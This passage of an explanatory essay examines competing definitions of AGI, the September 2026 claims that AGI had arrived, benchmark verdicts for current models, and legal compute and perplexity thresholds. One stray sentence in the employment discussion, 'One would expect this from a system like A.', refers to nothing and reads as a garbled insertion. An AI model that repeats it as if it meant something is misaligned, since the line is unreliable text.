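| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, late 2022 and mid-2026 | 3.2%, then 3.0% | 4.0%, then 3.3% |

Employment in the more exposed American jobs is 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or has grown where people use AI to support their own work.

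The French results are similar in two respects. The gap between more and less exposed jobs shrinks with age, and firms that use AI intensively have not significantly reduced their total employment compared with other firms. In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, has said that AI is certainly changing how people work but may not be eliminating whole jobs. One would expect this from a system like A.

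None of the three studies shows that AI caused the changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the American gap shrinks when they take education into account, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data do. The French economists did not measure how intensively firms used AI until early 2026, long after the differences in hiring had appeared. In Canada, hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi suspects that firms overhired during the pandemic.

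Other evidence is just as mixed. Banque de France (2026) found that euro area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect on jobs, partly because firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

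Even a proven effect would be a poor sign of AGI. The American gap began to open in 2023, when the available models fell far short of most definitions. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a small change for a year in which AI improved greatly. Employment figures may lag behind ability or mostly reflect something else, and in either case nobody could use them to work out how good the best systems are.

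### Is paid work a good yardstick?

The case for economic definitions is that people can observe the result and have reason to care about it. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, by 4gravitons, makes this case in response to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks "general intelligence" is an outdated scientific idea like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. 4gravitons largely agrees about the science but thinks AGI makes sense as a kind of product, like a word processor. Handling words takes many different abilities, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and no scientist needs a theory of "general word processing". Word processors changed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did. Similarly, an AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

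This is a good answer to Vallor, because a product can be useful and recognisable even if its abilities have no scientific unity. But it doesn't help much with borderline cases, such as systems that can do a large part of many jobs. People disagree about whether these systems are AGI, and the answer matters more to them than exactly when a typewriter with a memory becomes a word processor.

Togelius's main objection is that the list of economically important tasks keeps changing. Monks copied books by hand, and typesetters arranged type, until machines did the work. If we take the economic definition literally, Togelius argues, civilisation has already reached AGI several times. That is an exaggeration, because the printing press took over one task, and no single machine has ever been able to do 90% of the important tasks of its day.

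The underlying problem is real, though, and it is worse for definitions that measure work by its value. Suppose people earn $100 billion for all the work in an economy, and a new system can do $90 billion of it. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to $9 billion, while the rest still costs $10 billion. The system now does only 9/19 of the economy's work by value, or 47%. It met the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" when it was released, but it no longer does because its success lowered the price of the work it does.

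One solution is to fix the list of tasks and their values at a particular date. Togelius considers a list from January 2025 and finds it too short-lived for such a famous concept, since a definition written the next year would use a different list. But statisticians handle the same problem when they measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods and stating the year. People could test a dated definition such as "able to do 90% of the paid computer work of 2025", and it would still mean the same thing in 2035. Togelius also considers a system able to do all tasks that ever become valuable. That definition is indeed untestable, because testers would have to wait decades to find out what those tasks were.

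Prices also matter whenever a definition requires a system to be competitive. If a system costs $20 an hour to run, it undercuts professionals who earn $40 an hour but not those who earn $10. By Togelius's definition, it could be AGI in one country and not in another, or become AGI when electricity gets cheaper. This is the right result for an employer, but reporting the ability and the cost separately would be better for someone who wants to know what the system can do.

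If AGI is defined by the work machines have taken over, whether a system qualifies can depend partly on the law. A system that diagnoses illness as well as a doctor might still not take over the job in a country where only doctors may sign prescriptions. Alliancy suggests that French rules on ending permanent contracts encourage firms to hire fewer people instead of dismissing staff. The same system could therefore cause redundancies in one country and a slow decline in hiring in another.

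Economic definitions also leave out whatever people do without pay. Looking after a toddler counts as work when a childminder does it but not when a grandparent does. Togelius lists being a good friend and making a carbonara among the things that people might or might not count as thinking, and only the second has much of a market. Economic definitions do count many unpaid abilities indirectly, because a nurse or a manager needs some of what makes a good friend. But they then weight each ability by what employers will pay for it, which is a strange way to decide how general a mind is. This weighting is acceptable for forecasting wages and unemployment, since the unpaid abilities have little effect on either.

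## Do the systems of 2026 meet the definitions?

By late 2026 there was no shortage of definitions of AGI, but the two most prominent people to announce its arrival didn't use one.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing that day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He then said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

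Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another part of the briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman had been less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

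Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia makes the chips that trained Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest is a good reason not to count Huang's word as evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false.

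Huang had accepted a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang thought this was already possible. Huang then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last, and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post left out the company test. Between the interview and the post, Huang told investors that AGI had arrived "for many tasks", according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*, which is an odd qualification because "general" refers to the range of tasks.

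Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web attributes to him OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, while the AGI Society found no particular definition, test or threshold in his remarks. The Society's reading fits better with his phrase "gray, fuzzy thing" and his leaving the verdict to readers.

Other people with a stake in AI were more cautious. Xataka reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella thought AGI was still very far off, and that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thought it was some years away. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch.

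### The case that AGI was already here

Better arguments for the claim appeared before Astra existed. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models already had the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of tasks, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up new tasks from instructions or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but still general-purpose.

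That comparison supports the claim that the models were general, but it is little evidence that they were good enough, because people call a computer general-purpose no matter how slow it is. Google DeepMind's Levels paper, which came out a few weeks later, also classed these models as general but rated them only as Emerging AGI.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a fuller case in Nature in February 2026 that current models qualify as AGI. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted by Daily Nous). They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. They reach their conclusion by judging machines the way we judge other people's intelligence, by what they say and do, without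 looking inside their heads.

They also answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but under François Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent. So the reply convinces only someone who already defines AGI by the skills a system has rather than how it acquires them.

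### Goals, bodies and look-up tables

Several readers of Daily Nous thought Chen and colleagues had dismissed other objections too quickly. Will Conner suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues grant that language models typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering questions accurately and doing nothing else.

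Conner's complaint is fair, because an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. But agents now do more than the oracle. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player what counts as winning, so a model that finishes a game has worked out a goal in an unfamiliar situation and pursued it. The model has not decided for itself to play, and that kind of independence matters for whether a machine is safe, or responsible for what it does. It is harder to see why it would matter for the range of tasks the machine can handle.

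Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body is a bias in favour of humans, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. Another reader, Daniel Story, replied that their own definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, or that moving isn't a cognitive task. Either answer would be a decision about the definition that no experiment on a model could refute.

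The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, an enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible typed message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin doesn't think language models are such tables. But because an unintelligent source can produce the same behaviour, what we know about how a machine works should affect what we infer from its answers. He is right about the word "intelligence", but most definitions of AGI avoid the issue because they are based only on what a system can do. An employer deciding whether to use the table would need to know only whether its answers were good.

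### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they signed in December 2024. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. They sort the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

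- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- The most accomplished people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

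The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a machine that equalled ordinary adults and experts at everything on the list would still fall two short of eight. Forrester, a research firm, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus helped write the much less demanding definition based on a well-educated adult.

Using the list against Huang is also a problem. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that failure would be strong evidence against it. A system could be general and still fall short of eight, just as most fit people have never won an Olympic medal.

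Marcus guessed that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The best candidates are the video games, because of the ARC-AGI-3 result, and the translation of proofs, because Astra has translated a famous and very difficult one. Neither result quite meets the terms of the bet, because the ARC games are small and the proofs have to come from many areas of mathematics.

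### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which is connected with the conferences Ben Goertzel started, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It notes that none is generally accepted. Two of the oldest are the imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something its designers cannot explain. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

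Some of the proposals require a physical body. Astra operates software, so it can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or attend lectures in person unless someone connects it to a robot.

Most of the existing results are OpenAI's own. The descriptions of the office tests come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
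|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a text command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in more than 100 subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

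Astra is probably much stronger at mathematics than at office work, as this table suggests, but the percentages don't prove it because the tests differ in difficulty. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is very likely higher than any one person could score across so many subjects. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench might be well below what a competent office worker would score, or above it, and we would need human scores on the same tasks to know.

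Brockman had proposed a standard for uneven systems in the spring. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he described himself then as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to stay jagged, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By that standard, a system's lowest scores matter most. In September he argued from strengths instead, saying that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same screens that people use, according to the summary in Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. That argument supports the claim of breadth, but it doesn't show that the minimum has risen far enough.

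### Which system are people judging?

Someone who asks whether "OpenAI's AI" is AGI could mean the model alone, the model in a harness, a team of agents, or everything the company has built, and the answer may differ for each.

Changing the harness alone can greatly change a result, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Franzen (2026) notes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Nvidia had already reported 100% on the benchmark's public games in August, using its own harness. For most purposes it makes sense to judge the model and harness together, because that is what people use. But if engineers write a new harness for every kind of task, some of the system's generality comes from the engineers' work.

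The Navier–Stokes proof shows why the larger units matter. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They can. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The AGI Society explains that these agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and that Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. (Credit for the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

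People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are therefore crediting it with another system's discovery. Astra formalised the proof, which was a considerable feat but requires a different skill from finding it.

Comparing a team with one person is also odd. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their total was 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. The fair comparison would be with a large research institute, and even a good one may fail to solve such a problem. But a model, unlike a person, can be copied 10,000 times, and it would be strange to ignore that ability when judging what the technology can do. It seems best to report the number of agents and the time along with the result.

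Copying a model does more for its capability than for its breadth. Copies can correct occasional mistakes by voting. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority vote of three copies will be wrong on only about 0.3% of questions. But voting doesn't help with a kind of task the model can't do at all, because its copies can't do it either.

Judging everything a company has built carries the opposite risk, because a company with a thousand narrow programs could cover a thousand tasks without having anything general. OpenAI's charter does not rule out such a collection. Marcus and Brundage do, by saying that ten completely separate systems may not share the tasks, although they allow some tailoring, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. A simpler rule would be to ask whether a user can give any task to the same system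 without first choosing a program for it. A system that sends work to specialised models without telling the user could pass this test, which seems right provided it can also handle tasks for which nobody built a specialised model.

### The verdicts

The judgments in the table apply to the released models of late 2026, each in a harness that a customer could use. The leading models are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Many of the results on office work are for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

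| Definition | What it asks | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI is Here* | Reason, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks | Models learn unfamiliar games and complete many office tasks | Met |
| Competent AGI, from the Levels paper | Match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Superb mathematics, mixed office results, no full comparison with skilled adults | Undecided |
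| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Great breadth, but weak at learning over months | Undecided |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in all ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57%, and newer models still lack lasting memory | Not met |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do every typical cognitive task and survive months of searching for a weak point | The best models still slip on easy questions about pictures | Not met |
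| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, but at most 81.2% with the standard harness | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | 41–73% on tests of computer work | Undecided |
| Togelius's version | Do about 90% of important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as a professional | The same tests | Undecided |
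| Nilsson's employment test | Be able to learn any of thousands of jobs, including physical ones | Strong at computer work, not at cleaning houses | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do at least eight of ten tasks | Good evidence for about two | Not met |

*AGI is Here* sets the easiest standard to meet because it requires only that a system attempt tasks, not that it achieve professional results. Forrester also concludes that AGI has arrived, based on criteria it published in August 2025. A system at its first stage, "competent AGI", needs to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra meets that standard, but a good narrow system might too. Forrester's general definition of AGI refers to goals across domains, so Forrester is applying the label before systems have most of the generality that definition describes.

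Astra does not meet the definition based on a well-educated adult because it lacks lasting memory. Forrester says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run", and the definition does not allow outside tools to make up for this. A single gap is also enough to fail Legg's standard. ARC Prize expects an AGI to solve its games with the standard harness, and no model has done so.

The other verdicts are undecided because nobody has run the right test. To find out whether a model is Competent AGI, testers would need a broad sample of ordinary cognitive work and scores for skilled adults on the same tasks. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that current models often fail, so a model that scores 59% may still do 90% of ordinary tasks well. The score may also leave out a great deal of human help. In one anecdote, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6, an older model,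 had moved some playlists from one music service to another, but only with three hours of supervision.

Halperin has also looked for signs of AGI in the bond market. He argues that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. These rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. This suggests that investors don't expect explosive economic growth, but it is much weaker evidence about what the models can do, because investors may think that firms will be slow to use them.

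### Facts and words

Some of the disagreement over these verdicts is factual, and testing could resolve it. Testers could run the ten-domain tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, or give a model and a new employee the same job for three months and compare how much each learned. Presumably Brockman would expect the model to keep up with the employee and Marcus would expect it to still be making its first-week mistakes in the third month, so either result would settle an important argument between them.

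More testing would not settle some other disagreements. Suppose everyone accepted that a model does 85% of computer work as well as a professional, forgets what it learns unless software stores it, has no body and never chooses its own projects. Chen and colleagues could still say that it was generally intelligent, and Conner could still deny it. Whether it met the charter's definition would still depend on how much of the world's valuable work is physical. Huang's claim would be no easier to assess, because he has not said what would make it false.

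## What would a useful label for the most advanced systems have to do?

Some of the argument about the systems of 2026 would disappear if people stopped using the word "AGI", and Toner thinks they should. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point. This vagueness did no harm when the best AI systems were spam filters and chess engines, because listeners only needed to understand that "AGI" meant something far more capable and less specialised. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners need to know which definition a speaker has in mind. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain.

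The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. Someone driving from the East Coast can head for "the Bay Area" for days without going wrong, but near the end they have to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and "the Bay Area" is too vague to settle that choice.

Irving's comparison is more favorable to the concept of AGI than Toner's. The Bay Area is a real place that a driver can reach, even though people disagree about where it begins. Similarly, a vague boundary doesn't show that AGI isn't a real goal.

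The comparison assumes that the possible destinations are close together. "The Bay Area" works as directions because a driver who picks the wrong city loses only about an hour, and it would work poorly if the cities were far apart. Because AI capabilities are jagged, AI could meet one definition of AGI many years before it meets the next. Whether the term "AGI" served people well therefore depends partly on how far apart the definitions turn out to be, which nobody knows yet.

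### Should people drop the word?

Toner thinks "AGI" was useful until about 2022. Hanna and Bender (2025) are harsher in *The Myth of AGI*. They call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They say the promise of AGI attracts private and public money and helps companies avoid accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

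A useful label should let people hold companies accountable for what they promise. A company that promises AGI can choose a definition later, whereas everyone could see whether it had built a bridge it promised by 2030. OpenAI still uses the term for something it intends to supply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* lists "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among the company's three core goals.

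But some definitions are inconvenient for companies selling AGI. ARC Prize, for example, used its definition to deny that AGI had arrived. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which is hard to maintain about systems that now operate computers and find mathematical proofs.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In the "illusion of consensus", a shared word hides that researchers want different things. In the "goal lottery", luck or money leads a field to adopt a goal with little merit, and their example is OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work.

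The trap most relevant to generality is "generality debt". A developer who calls a system general can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, much as programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that someone will have to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts, whether developers could train it for any task, and whether its performance surprises people. A system could easily be general in one of these senses and narrow in another.

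They recommend many specific goals instead of one. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even harder to test than AGI. Their argument also gives less reason to abandon the word than their title implies. They point out that people disagree about what privacy and fairness are, and that such disagreement can be healthy as long as it is open. They exempt Google DeepMind's Levels paper from their criticism of the illusion of consensus because it calls for people to examine their disagreements about AGI. So researchers should say what they mean by AGI, which they can do without giving up the word.

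There are also practical reasons to keep the term "AGI", starting with the fact that the public already knows it. In October 2026, CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* gave it an entry that included both Jensen Huang's claim that AGI is here and Stanford University's description of the term as "controversial". If the critics stop using the term, the companies will keep using it and face less argument about what it means.

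New terms also become vague. After ChatGPT came out, people coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which Toner sarcastically calls "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because it is as far from present systems as AGI was twenty years ago, but one reader replied that its meaning had already begun to drift.

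"AGI" therefore seems harmless as a name for the field's long-standing goal, but it is a poor label when money, law or safety depends on whether a system qualifies.

### Six requirements

Toner finds that people mostly use "AGI" either to predict that everything will change once AI reaches some point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. Regulators have a third purpose, deciding who must do what. The requirements below are about whether a label helps the people who use it, unlike the Levels paper's six principles, which are about what a definition of AGI should measure.

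1. It should separate systems that differ in ways that matter. If every leading model qualifies, or none does, the label won't help anyone choose which to buy, study or restrict.
2. It should keep breadth and level apart. A system that does a thousand things adequately and one that does a single thing brilliantly call for different precautions, and one word for both hides which kind people are facing.
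3. Outsiders should be able to check it. Without that, the label is only a developer's opinion of its own product.
4. It should stay meaningful as systems improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. "Over 90% on MMLU" would have been a striking label in 2020 and is a useless one now.
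5. It should fit the decision it serves. People who worry about mass unemployment need to know whether AI can adapt to new jobs, and people who worry about extinction need to know whether AI could survive without us.
6. Nobody who profits from the verdict should give it. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite financial interests in whether AGI had arrived, and for six years OpenAI's own board was to decide.

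In the last case, the direction of the bias depends on the label's consequences. A company selling a product wants the grandest label available, but if that label brings a limit or a legal duty, the company would prefer its model to fall just short.

Some of these requirements conflict. The properties that outsiders can check most easily, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, are seldom the ones people care about. Suppose a rule covers any model that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The rule would cover a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year, but not an equally capable model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ next year. Regulators could test abilities directly instead, but testing takes time, access and judgment, and companies can dispute the results. Kinniment,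 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are "getting harder to measure".

Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar conflict in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, so they needed a definition of that work. It has to still work when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition, easy for anyone to apply and impossible to evade, but it would also restrict safety research, so they chose a more complicated one that exempts some work. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.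 That bias is sensible for a limit but would be bad for a scientist trying to measure progress accurately.

### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers have had to settle these conflicts, and the two best-known laws do so without the word "AGI". The European Union's AI Act uses a test of "significant generality", which is close to the two-condition criterion with a low threshold. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, concerns "frontier models".

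| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | General-purpose AI model | Foundation model |
| Test of breadth | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Broad training data, general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks |
| Stricter category | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Computing for the stricter category | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
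| Size of the company | Not part of the definition | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

Both laws keep breadth and level separate, describing breadth in words and using computing as a stand-in for level. California's law depends more on the number, which is part of its definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model, however capable. In Europe, what a model can do overrides the computing figure for general-purpose models, so a chess program that exceeds the figure is still too narrow to count. The European Commission can also put a model into the systemic-risk category even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

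That has become a problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, these included some that advanced the frontier. If so, some of the world's best models are not frontier models under Californian law. McCandlish says the rules have already failed to cover an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face because they rely on this threshold.

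Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would burden it. Still, outsiders have to take the figures on trust, because the leading companies normally keep their training computation secret.

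Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Congress could act first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure of the resulting model, rather than of the computing that goes into it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took it up on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would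 have to show adequate safeguards before going past each one. They would use perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations to decide where a model stands.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take a passage the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that really came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (where *n* = *N*):

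log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a passage. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

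Pachocki gives approximate scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
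| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

A limit on perplexity is attractive because it could cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. Nobody knew in advance that mathematical discoveries would appear at about 0.76, so no mathematics benchmark would have given OpenAI a reason to stop at 0.80. But if nobody can predict what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, there is also no particular reason to set the limit there rather than at 0.73 or 0.65.

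Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting text is not a task that anyone directly cares about.
- Perplexity doesn't register improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In particular, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity unchanged.
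- No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

Perplexity per token is hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, even when they predict the text equally well. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

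Ignoring later training is a more serious problem. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Over that period, a limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, develops this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). The article welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own record in return. It refers to log-perplexity by its other name, pretraining loss. To compare loss with ability, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

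| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

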